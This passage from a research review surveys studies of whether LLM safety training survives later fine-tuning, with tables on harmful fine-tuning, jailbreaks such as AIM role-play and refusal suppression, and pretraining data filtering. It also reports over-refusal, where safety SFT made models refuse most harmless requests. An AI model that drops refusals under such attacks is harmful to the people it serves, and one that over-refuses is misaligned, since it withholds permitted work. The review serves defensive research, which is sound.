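*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* approaches the same problem with a theory that follows a model from one training step to the next. It tracks S, the probability that the model gives a safe answer. In the simplest version, an answer is a single token and training on one token has no special effect on similar ones. (The paper calls this the identity kernel.) One step of SFT then changes S by approximately

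ΔS = η S(1 − S) [ Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) pᵢ − S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ² ]

Here η is the learning rate, and pᵢ is the share of token i in the training data. aᵢ is the share of the model's safe answers that consist of token i, and bᵢ is the same share for its unsafe answers.

The sum that contains pᵢ is the driving force. It is positive if the training data look more like the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones, and negative if the reverse is true. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state. The sum of squares in each term measures how concentrated the model's answers are on a few wordings. It equals 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it divides its refusals evenly among ten wordings. A model that nearly always refuses, and uses few wordings to do so, has a strong rebound force pulling it away from safety.

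Safety can fall slowly even when the force is strong. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one safe and one unsafe, and the later training data contain only the unsafe one. Then the driving force is −1 and the rebound force is 1 − 2S. The table shows the first step of training for two models.

| | Model safe 90% of the time | Model safe 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Driving force | −1 | −1 |
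| Rebound force | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| S(1 − S) | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Change in S, in units of η | −0.162 | −0.0196 |

Training pushes slightly harder on the safer model, but its safety falls about eight times more slowly at first because its unsafe answer starts with a very low probability. Once its safety has dropped to 90%, it declines as the other model did, only later. In this simple case, the model that starts safer can never end up less safe after the same number of steps.

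The crossing that Ji's team observed must then have some other cause. The extra training may have made the models' safe answers narrower, which would strengthen the rebound force. Alternatively, a model with more training on BeaverTails may have learned more about what BeaverTails requests look like, so that each unsafe example had a wider effect. No one has directly tested either explanation.

The formula also suggests how harmless data could erode refusals. If the training data favour neither kind of answer, the driving force is zero, leaving only the rebound force. In the example with two possible answers, that force would pull S back towards 50%.

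For real models, the theory adds up these terms over every position in an answer and accounts for how much training on one text changes the model's predictions for another. The researchers could not measure the forces in a model of that size, so they could only check whether models behave roughly as the theory predicts.

### A fast return, but not to the same place

The safety experiments in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* used base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B that had been briefly trained to follow instructions. The researchers had Qwen 3 write safe answers to 8,192 requests from the BeaverTails dataset. They trained the models on those answers for different numbers of steps, and then on the dataset's original unsafe answers.

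The models quickly returned to their starting level of safety, however long the safety training had lasted. Harmful behaviour was just as easy to reverse. The researchers trained models on bad advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too (emergent misalignment). A few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misbehaviour.

This experiment varied the length of training more than the amount of data. The safety runs lasted up to 1,024 steps, and the hardware settings imply 16 examples per step unless the researchers combined several batches into one update. At 16 examples per step, a 512-step run would go through all 8,192 examples once, and the longest run twice.

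Longer safety training did have a lasting effect, but it appeared only when the researchers trained the models on the safe answers again. For a fair comparison, they picked versions whose safety rate had returned to within half a percentage point of the original. The longer the first round of safety training, the faster these versions became safe again.

To measure some of what remained in Gemma, the researchers took the versions that had returned to their original safety rate and calculated the probability that each gave to the tokens of the safe answers. The table shows averages over three training runs, and its last column converts the average log-probability into a geometric mean probability.

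| Steps of safety training before the reversal | Log-probability per token | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −1.380 | 25.2% |
| 128 | −1.148 | 31.7% |
| 256 | −1.106 | 33.1% |
| 512 | −1.072 | 34.2% |
| 1,024 | −1.044 | 35.2% |

After the unsafe training, the model gave safe answers no more often than the original model did, but it still assigned them a higher probability. About 70% of this increase was present with only 128 steps of safety training. Some of that may have nothing to do with safety, since the unsafe training used the same requests and would have made the subject matter more familiar. The further rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence that longer safety training leaves a larger effect. The paper argues, reasonably, that a simple pull towards the pretraining text can't explain an effect that depends on how long the safety training lasted.

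Traces of earlier safety training could help a developer who still controls a model, because repairing its safety would take less training. This is consistent with the finding in *Safety at One Shot* that a single example restored most refusals. It doesn't help when a user has deliberately made a released model unsafe, since that user has no reason to repair it. Harmful training can leave traces too. Models that had learned to misbehave and had then been corrected went back to misbehaving faster if the original bad training had been longer.

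### Larger sets followed by harmless training

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LoX* that more safety training could do much to preserve safety when the later training data were harmless. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with DPO on four different amounts of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between pairs of answers. They then fine-tuned each version on school mathematics and tested it on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o mini gave the answer the worst of five scores. The step counts in the table are calculated from the paper's settings (batches of 128 and three passes over the data). The last column gives the 95% range for the attack success rate (ASR) after the mathematics training, reflecting the uncertainty from testing only 100 requests.

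| Preference pairs | DPO steps | ASR before mathematics | ASR after mathematics | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 527 | 0% | 53% | 43% to 62% |
| 32,800 | 769 | 0% | 32% | 24% to 42% |
| 45,000 | 1,055 | 1% | 36% | 27% to 46% |
| 65,600 | 1,538 | 0% | 15% | 9% to 23% |

The models trained on the smallest and largest sets differ by 38 points, and with 100 requests per model the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 50. The difference between the two middle sets could easily be chance, because with so few requests, two models that both have a true unsafe rate of about 50% can easily differ by 14 points.

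These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 33% for the smallest set instead of 53%, and another table in the paper gives 47% for the smallest set and 11% for the largest. If 33% were right, the advantage of the largest set would shrink to 18 points, with a range of about 6 to 30, which would still favour the larger set. But these ranges only account for the choice of test requests, and each figure seems to come from a single training run. In the experiments by Fraser's team, repeating the same fine-tuning could change the result by nine points. The trend is probably real for this model, but its size is uncertain.

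All four versions looked equally safe before the mathematics training. A developer who stopped adding data when the ASR reached zero would have used at most 22,500 pairs and ended up with a much less durable model. Safety test results that stop improving as data are added are therefore weak evidence that more safety data would be useless.

However, part of the difference may have little to do with refusals. The researchers applied DPO directly to the pretrained model, with no SFT stage, and the version trained on 22,500 pairs was still a very poor assistant, scoring 1.36 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.08 for the version trained on 65,600. Some of its answers to harmful requests may have avoided the worst safety score because they were useless. Training on mathematics problems could then have taught it to answer questions properly, including harmful ones. Its safety would seem to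 have collapsed, when in fact it had been less safe to begin with than it appeared.

### Other models and other later training

Perin and colleagues repeated the comparison between the smallest and largest sets with a second model, Mistral, and with other data for the later training, including Alpaca and ten examples designed to make a model obey every instruction. They averaged the results for the obedience examples over three runs.

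| Model | Preference pairs | ASR after mathematics | ASR after Alpaca | ASR after obedience examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 22,500 | 47% | 69% | 69% |
| | 65,600 | 11% | 32% | 84% |
| Mistral, 7B | 22,500 | 12% | 80% | 48% |
| | 65,600 | 22% | 69% | 37% |

With Llama, the larger safety set helped against both harmless datasets but not against the ten obedience examples. In three runs each with those examples, the smaller-set model reached 65%, 65% and 78%, and the larger-set model reached 85%, 78% and 90%. Three runs each are too few to show that the larger set made things worse, but these results make a large benefit very unlikely.

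Mistral's results are inconclusive. With the larger safety set, the model did worse after later training on mathematics and better after later training on Alpaca, but both differences are barely within the range that chance could produce with 100 requests. Its three runs on the obedience examples gave 68%, 0% and 42%, which vary so much that the average of 37% is close to meaningless.

Mistral also had less safety training for the same amount of data, because the researchers trained it for one pass over the data instead of three. Its 65,600 pairs took about 512 steps, nearly the same number as Llama's 22,500 pairs. If durability depends more on the length of safety training than on the number of different examples, that would help explain why Mistral gained so little, although the two models differ in many other ways.

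Even the largest set gave limited protection against openly harmful data. The Llama version trained on 65,600 pairs had an attack success rate of 63% after further training on 100 harmful examples. Perin and colleagues did not run this test on the versions trained on smaller sets.

### Strengthening safety without more data

Perin's team also subtracted the model's weights before safety training from its weights afterward, and broke the result into directions ranked from strongest to weakest. During the mathematics training, the share of the overall change along the ten strongest directions fell to 39% of its previous value in the version with 22,500 pairs, but only to 56% in the version with 65,600. The other two versions were in between.

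One possible reason is simply that longer safety training moves the weights further, so that the same mathematics training displaces a smaller part of the change. The method that gives *LoX* its name, low-rank extrapolation, provides some support for this. It strengthens the safety change without any further training:

W_new = W_base + ΔW + α P(ΔW)

W_base is the weights before safety training, and ΔW is the change that safety training made to them. P keeps only the few strongest components of that change (six for Llama with 65,600 pairs). Setting α to 1.25 makes those components 2.25 times as large.

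| Later training | 22,500 pairs | 22,500 pairs, strengthened | 65,600 pairs | 65,600 pairs, strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47% | 13% | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 69% | 56% | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | – | – | 52% | 7% |
| Obedience examples | 69% | 81% | 84% | 42% |
| 100 harmful examples | – | – | 63% | 9% |

After mathematics training, the strengthened smaller-set model had an ASR of 13%, close to the 11% of the model trained on nearly three times as much safety data. Strengthening adds no information about which requests to refuse, so at least some of the benefit of more safety training may come from making the same change larger. But after training on Alpaca, the strengthened model had an ASR of 56%, compared with 32% for the model with more data, so the extra pairs or the extra steps contributed something that strengthening did not.

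The method lowered the helpfulness of the model trained on the larger set from 2.08 to 1.79 and reduced some of its refusals to the single word "No". Larger values of α made the model produce nonsense. When the learning rate of the mathematics training was high enough, the strengthened model was no safer than the ordinary one. The 42% for the obedience examples is an average of three very different runs (12%, 38% and 77%).

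### The size of the rise and the level reached

Guan and colleagues tested a single amount of safety data on three chat models that already had their developers' safety training. They gave one copy of each model additional DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs and left another copy unchanged. They then fine-tuned both copies on 20,000 harmless examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The table shows ASR before and after this fine-tuning, under the AIM role-play attack and refusal suppression.

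| Model | AIM, original | AIM, with added DPO | Refusal suppression, original | Refusal suppression, with added DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 83.3% → 84.9% | 1.3% → 41.0% | 34.9% → 51.9% | 0.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.6% → 39.3% | 0% → 2.9% | 29.7% → 35.8% | 0% → 14.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 23.3% → 96.2% | 6.7% → 86.9% | 21.7% → 30.4% | 4.8% → 13.1% |
| Average | 41.1% → 73.5% | 2.7% → 43.6% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 1.7% → 14.9% |

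After later training, the models with added safety training had an average ASR of 44% under AIM, compared with 74% for the originals. Their ASR had risen more, by 41 points compared with 32, so by that measure they were less durable. The extra training was still clearly worthwhile, because the final level is what matters when deciding whether to do it.

Comparing the rises also makes the DPO models look slightly worse than they should, because the original small Qwen already complied with 83% of requests under AIM and had little room to get worse. A better measure is how much of the DPO models' advantage remained. On average, it shrank from 38 points to 30 under AIM and from 27 to 25 under refusal suppression.

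The averages mask big differences between models. Llama's advantage under AIM grew from 17 points to 36, because the original got much worse while the DPO version hardly changed. The larger Qwen lost nearly all its resistance to AIM with or without the added training, and its remaining nine-point advantage is of little practical use when the ASR is 87%. The same model held up well under refusal suppression, so durability can depend on the attack as much as on the safety data.

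Testing only plain requests would have missed most of this, because the DPO models' average ASR on those rose only from 0.4% to 3.6%. The DPO models also lost some unwanted refusals. Their average over-refusal rate fell from 27.7% to 17.5%, mainly because the small Qwen refused fewer harmless requests.

The experiment compares added safety training with none, so it can't show whether the effect of 50,000 pairs would have lasted longer than that of 5,000. Guan's team trained models on up to 63,094 pairs, but measured the effect of quantity only before any further fine-tuning.

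### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Safety training compared | Later training | Effect of more safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | SFT on 1,000 to 10,000 examples | Unsafe answers from the same dataset | Faster fall, worse final score |
| *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* | SFT for up to 1,024 steps | Unsafe answers from the same dataset | Equally fast return, faster relearning |
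| Perin and colleagues, Llama | DPO on 22,500 to 65,600 pairs | Mathematics or Alpaca | Lower final ASR |
| Perin and colleagues, Llama | DPO on 22,500 or 65,600 pairs | Ten obedience examples | No improvement |
| Perin and colleagues, Mistral | DPO on 22,500 or 65,600 pairs | All three | Unclear |
| Guan and colleagues | DPO on 5,406 pairs, or none added | Alpaca | Larger rise, lower final ASR |

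The kind of later training best predicts whether more safety training helped. All the clear benefits came when the later data was harmless, and more safety training did not help in any comparison where the later data rewarded unsafe or unconditional compliance.

A plausible reason is that training on unsafe answers keeps weakening refusals for as long as the model still refuses, while harmless data weaken them only as a side effect of learning a new task, and this damage can stop once the model has adapted. In Qi's experiments with dialogue summaries, most of the damage came in the first ten steps, and hundreds more added little. Stronger safety training may therefore only delay the loss of refusals when the later data are unsafe, but it could preserve them when the data are harmless.

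The training objective could also explain the difference. The studies in which more safety training failed to help mostly used SFT, while those in which it helped used DPO, which also lowers the probability of rejected answers. Only the obedience examples can distinguish the two explanations, because there DPO came before hostile later data. The larger set didn't help there either, which suggests that the later data matter more than the objective, but this is a single comparison on one model, with three runs on each side.

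Ji's largest safety set had 10,000 examples and Perin's smallest had 22,500 pairs, so the benefit might begin only with larger sets. It might also begin only with longer training, since none of the studies that varied the amount of data kept the number of training steps the same.

The studies also measured safety differently. Ji and colleagues averaged a safety score over all answers, which can drop if just a few answers become much worse. Perin's team counted only the most harmful answers, leaving out moderately harmful ones.

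The most worrying claim, which comes from Ji's experiments, is that more safety data leave a model less safe after an attack. This claim also has the weakest support. The closest later study used requests from the same dataset and found that models returned to unsafe behavior equally fast however long their safety training was. It did not find that the models with the most safety training ended up less safe. The study used newer models, different safe answers and a very low learning rate, so it isn't an exact replication. Within the range tested in both studies, more SFT on safe answers did not protect a model against later training on unsafe ones.

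Few other studies have varied how much safety data a model gets before later training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) describes training a model on BeaverTails subsets of different sizes before harmful and benign fine-tuning, but it mainly studies how closely the safety data resemble the later data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) addresses a different question. It varied the number of safety examples mixed into the later training and found similar attack success rates across the amounts it tried.

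Later training does not always override earlier training, whatever the amount of safety data. In *Alignment Inertia*, researchers fine-tuned two models on up to 1,500 examples of a new content moderation policy. When the new policy conflicted with a model's earlier decision, the model kept that decision 36% to 88% of the time. These decisions, some of them lenient, were about whether to remove a post, not whether to refuse a harmful request. The training examples also covered many kinds of post, whereas harmful fine-tuning teaches one simple rule.

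To test quantity directly, researchers would train copies of one model on, say, 2,000 and 50,000 safety examples for the same number of steps, then fine-tune both on harmful and benign data. They would also need more test requests than the 100 Perin's team used. Using 1,000 would shrink the difference that chance alone could easily produce between two models from about 14 points to about four. Variation between training runs would then be the larger source of error.

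## Which safety examples last, and what topping them up achieves

Two safety sets of the same size can lose their effect at different speeds, depending on how varied their refusals are and how closely they resemble the later training data. Instead of building a bigger initial set, a developer who controls the later training can mix some safety examples into each new round. In one comparison, a few hundred examples added during later training protected a model better than several thousand added at the start.

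### Varied refusals

The theory in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* predicts that a model loses its safety faster if it always refuses in the same words. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. In the narrowest set, every answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The next set used ten such sentences. For the third, Qwen 3 wrote a full answer to each request, and for the most varied set, it rewrote those answers in ten styles, including witty, poetic and technical.

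Models trained on more varied answers started out safer, so the researchers compared how fast safety fell from the same level. It fell faster in the models trained on narrower sets, whether the later data were unsafe answers or harmless Alpaca instructions.

The result supports the paper's advice to vary safety data, but variety wasn't the only difference. Qwen's answers were presumably much longer than the one-sentence templates, so the models trained on them had more tokens per request. The models that started out safer would also have fallen to any given level of safety later in the unsafe training, when the updates were probably smaller. The experiment also can't show whether varied refusals last longer on new requests, because it tested the models on the same requests used in training.

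### Refusals that give reasons

Qwen's full answers may also have lasted longer because they had room to explain what was wrong with a request. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea much further by training reasoning models on chains of thought that apply written safety policies to a request before answering it. OpenAI reported better resistance to jailbreaks and less over-refusal, but it measured both in finished models, not after further fine-tuning. Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 also describe the model at release.

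Refusals that give reasons might last longer because they tie refusal to the content of a request rather than to a stock opening. They might also disappear just as fast if later training on short, direct answers teaches the model to skip the reasoning. The four-set experiment can't settle this because the sets differed in length and wording as well as in any reasons given.

### Similarity to the later data

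*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tested whether safety lasts longer when the safety data differ from the later training data. The researchers trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations, plus some or all of 7,774 harmful requests from BeaverTails, paired with Llama 2 Chat's answers.

To measure similarity, they ran each example through a model that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and recorded its internal state at the last token of the answer. If f(z) is that state for example z, the similarity of two examples is

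cos(z, z′) = f(z) · f(z′) / ( |f(z)| |f(z′)| )

This equals 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers averaged each safety example's similarity to the examples in a later dataset. They then trained separate models on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar safety examples, the same number of least similar ones, or a random selection. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that got harmful answers.

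| Model | Later training | 1,000 similar | 1,000 dissimilar | 5,000 similar | 5,000 dissimilar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 21.7% | 21.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| | Alpaca | 48.3% | 45.3% | 44.7% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| | Dialogue summaries | 55.0% | 47.7% | 39.0% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| | 100 harmful examples | 76.7% | 76.3% | 67.0% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| 13B | None | 30.0% | 24.7% | 16.7% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
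| | Alpaca | 56.0% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| | Dialogue summaries | 85.7% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| | 100 harmful examples | 89.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 76.3% | 73.3% |

After later training, the models with dissimilar safety data were safer in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The 10.33-point gap that the paper highlights matches the larger model's results after training on dialogue summaries (80.3% and 70.0%). But the larger models trained on similar data were already about six points less safe on average before any later training, so only about four points of that gap reflect durability. The smaller models are easier to compare because they started out equally safe. Their gaps after harmless training were 3 to 7 points, and with about 300 test requests, any one of those gaps could be due to chance.

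The size of the safety set mattered more than similarity. The full set contained all the similar examples, and models trained on it ended up safer than those trained on any subset. These models learned their refusals through SFT, so the benefit of more safety data before harmless later training isn't limited to DPO. Extra training steps can't explain much of the benefit, because using the full set instead of 1,000 examples made training only about 13% longer.

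Larger safety sets even helped a little against harmful data, unlike in the experiments by Ji's and Perin's teams. After training on 100 harmful examples, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 76.3% of requests if it had first trained on 1,000 random safety examples, and 64.0% if it had trained on the full safety set. For the larger model, the figures were 84.0% and 73.3%.

The paper advises developers to keep their safety sets private, because anyone who has the set could choose fine-tuning data that resemble it. It also suggests that companies offering fine-tuning could give each customer a model whose safety data are unlike the customer's own. The measured effect of similarity is a weak argument for secrecy, because a hundred harmful examples did far more damage, and people can write those without seeing the safety set. Secrecy also prevents well-meaning customers from reusing the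 safety data in their own training.

### Mixing safety examples into later training

Perin and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on the Llama 2 model they had trained on 65,600 preference pairs. They added safety examples to the later training data, following the method of *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*.

| Later training | Safety examples added | ASR without them | ASR with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 11% | 0% |
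| Alpaca | 2.5% | 32% | 4% |
| Dolly | 2.5% | 52% | 0% |
| Ten obedience examples | 1 example | 84% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 3 examples | 63% | 57% |

A small share of safety data almost eliminated the damage from training on harmless data, but adding three safety examples to 100 harmful ones made no clear difference. Larger amounts reduce the damage more, as Qi's test with equal numbers of refusals and harmful examples showed. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, adding ten safety examples to the same 100 harmful ones cut harmful answers from 64.0% to 44.3% in the smaller model with the full safety set.

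*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* also lets readers compare safety data used at the start with safety data added later. The added examples made up 3% of the later dataset, or roughly 1,560 for Alpaca and 480 for the dialogue summaries. The table shows harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Safety examples at the start | Added later | After Alpaca | After dialogue summaries |
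|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 7,774 | None | 32.3% | 29.7% |
| None | 3% | 31.7% | 17.7% |
| 7,774 | 3% | 21.7% | 2.7% |

When the model was fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, adding 480 safety examples at that stage improved safety more than including 7,774 at the start. With Alpaca, adding about 1,560 worked roughly as well as the 7,774. Adding examples late has the advantage of keeping refusals in the training data while the model learns the new task. But the initial safety data still helped, since the models with both were the safest. The protection may fade if the next customer fine-tunes the model without adding safety examples.

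### Which examples to add

Few developers publish their safety data, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model write a substitute by inventing safety-related requests and answering them. They used a classifier to find unsafe answers, replaced these with safe ones, and aimed to make the corrected examples half of the safety data. They then fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, with safety data as 10% of the training mix. The table gives the average share of harmful answers across tasks.

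| Safety data in the mix | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis (public) | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Written by the model | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |
| Developer's original | 0.60% | – | – | – |

Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe than adding nothing, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. For OLMo 2, the only model whose original data were available, the model-written data worked about as well as the original.

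Most of the benefit for Llama 3 came from correcting its unsafe answers. Its average was 4.99% when the researchers only removed those answers, compared with 0.58% when they corrected them. Training on examples that the model already answered safely added little.

A larger share of safety data often made models less safe. As the share rose from 10% towards 30%, Llama 3's harmful answers to WildJailbreak requests after mathematics training increased from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data introduced noise. Larger sets may also have contained a smaller proportion of corrections, because unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of what the models wrote. *DataRx* (2026) similarly found that a few Aegis examples greatly reduced ASR after mathematics training, while adding more sometimes raised it. In *Unforgotten Safety*, the amount of safety data made little difference.

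### The cost in refused harmless requests

Fang and colleagues scored harmful answers and task accuracy, so their results don't show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured this side effect and found it to be large. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on three tasks in a row (code, German summaries and science questions), with 5,000 examples per task. They added the same 500 safety examples to each task, of which 350 were refusals and 150 were helpful answers to harmless requests that looked harmful.

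They used these examples either for ordinary SFT on the written answers or for distillation, which trained the model to reproduce the original model's scores for every possible next token in those answers. The table shows averages over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on the hard subset of OR-Bench.

| Training | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, ASR | Llama, over-refusal |
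|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and SFT on safety examples | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

SFT on the safety examples made Mistral far safer than the original model, so it taught new refusals as well as preserving old ones. But it also made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior, which is useful only if that behavior was good. Llama's ASR stayed low, but Mistral still answered half of the harmful requests.

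Scores on the three tasks were about the same with every method, so a customer who checked only those would miss the over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also raised the share of harmless requests among the 500 examples from 30% to 50%, using SFT and distillation together on two task orders. This reduced Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points and raised ASR by one to six. They did not vary the total number of safety examples, so a smaller set might have achieved similar safety with fewer drawbacks.

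The new refusals also seem to work differently inside Llama. Erasing the model's refusal direction removed 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after SFT on the safety examples. It is unknown whether refusals that don't depend on one direction survive further training better.

### Choosing examples to save data

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2025) tested how much careful selection can reduce the number of safety examples needed. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 from Bianchi's safety set, which includes some harmless requests and some safe answers that aren't refusals. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Many of these refusals also include reasons, so the result isn't evidence that bare refusals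 work better than reasoned ones.

The researchers then chose only refusals of harmful requests and balanced them across types of harm, a method they call behaviour-aware sampling. The table compares it with random selection, using ASR on attack prompts from SALAD-Bench. Without safety examples, ASR was about 58%.

| Safety examples | Random | Behaviour-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
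| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Interpolating between the rows suggests that it would take about 200 random examples to match 150 selected ones, and about 315 to match 250. In this range, selection reduced the number of examples needed by roughly a quarter. From 500 examples on, selected and random sets differed by less than a point. Over-refusal increased with the number of examples, which is another reason to prefer a small, selected set.

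According to the paper's abstract, adding 0.05% more data reduces harmfulness by 41%. That figure matches a result with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. The reduction is also measured against using no safety data, and choosing 100 examples at random already reduced harmfulness by 22%.

The main experiment may also not have measured durability, because the model appears to be the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training to lose. A smaller test on the post-trained Llama 3 is more relevant. With 100 examples, selection lowered that model's harmfulness score from 0.83 to 0.70 on a scale of 0 to 4.

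### Choosing the task data instead

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, add no safety examples. They leave out the parts of the new task data that do the most damage. For each example, they calculate the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the model's parameters:

G = ‖∇_θ L(x, y; θ)‖

Here L is the loss on answer y to prompt x, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The method drops the examples in each batch with unusually high or low losses, then trains on the remaining examples whose gradients are closest to the median, keeping about a fifth of the batch. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, averaged over four consecutive harmless tasks.

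| Task data used | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Training on a smaller, random selection of the data helped, but choosing the examples by gradient helped considerably more. Compared with training on all the data, average task performance was higher for both Qwen models and about the same for Llama. But the safety results varied widely between tasks, and the method needs 51% more computation.

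The examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers, unlike the longer replies that chat models usually give. This fits the suggestion by Qi's team that harmless data weaken refusals partly through a mismatch of style. It may also explain why models in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment ended up least safe when the science questions came last. Removing the examples worked much better than limiting the size of every update, which lowered ASR only to 31.2% for Qwen 2.5. The direction in which these examples push the model therefore probably matters too.

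### Who controls the later training

Adding safety examples and filtering task data protect a model only if whoever does the later training chooses to use them, as with the constraint on the first few tokens. A company that fine-tunes its own models for customers can do both in every job, whatever data the customer supplies. A business that downloads a model can also do both, but only if it knows about the risk and accepts the extra cost and over-refusal.

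Neither method helps against people who download a model to remove its refusals, so Perin and colleagues strengthen the model's weights before release. The developer of a model that anyone can download can influence only the training before release, including pretraining.

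## Putting safety data into pretraining

Some researchers have tried to make safety last by building it into pretraining. Pretraining covers far more subjects than post-training, so it can include safety data in contexts that no post-training set covers. A later rebound toward the base model's behavior would matter less if the base model was already fairly safe. Several studies also cite the elasticity theorem's claim that what a model learns from a larger dataset is harder to undo with later training.

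Researchers have changed the pretraining text in four main ways. They have removed harmful passages, rewritten them, added refusals or short judgments about safety, or added text about how AI systems behave. Most of the models in these experiments have 1 to 7 billion parameters, because researchers usually have to pretrain each version from scratch.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has produced the most durable result so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out biology text related to weapons. Their stronger filter used a keyword list and dropped 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A weaker version kept flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens if a classifier labeled them harmless. On a multiple-choice test of related but harmless biology, where guessing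 would score 25%, the unfiltered model got about 43% of the questions right and the weakly filtered one 34%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and report substantial resistance to relearning it through all 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

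O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They expect collecting good text to be harder, since the research dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their filtered models could also answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. They tested only knowledge, using multiple-choice questions, and their models performed well below the best of that size.

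This durability differs from that of a refusal because later training has to teach a filtered model facts it never learned. A model trained to refuse can still produce the harmful answer, so later training only has to remove the refusal.

Filtering does much less for behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien's team took a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had pretrained without toxic and harmful text, and fine-tuned it on 3,900 harmful examples for five passes. The model resisted this fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model did, and it was more vulnerable to one kind of prompt attack. The team suggests that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Both experiments fit this explanation, though the models differed in size as well as in what the filter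 removed.

A model can recover knowledge removed from its pretraining data if the remaining text implies it. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. Text about what a drug does counts as harmless, even if the effect is dangerous, while text naming a drug that would cause a chosen harm counts as harmful. The researchers removed all the harmful text, pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on the rest and taught it to refuse harmful questions. After harmless fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time, apparently by working backwards from effects to drugs. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the rate close to zero but also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. O'Brien's team deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, which may partly explain why their models had so little to work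 back from. They measured no loss of general knowledge outside biology.

### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

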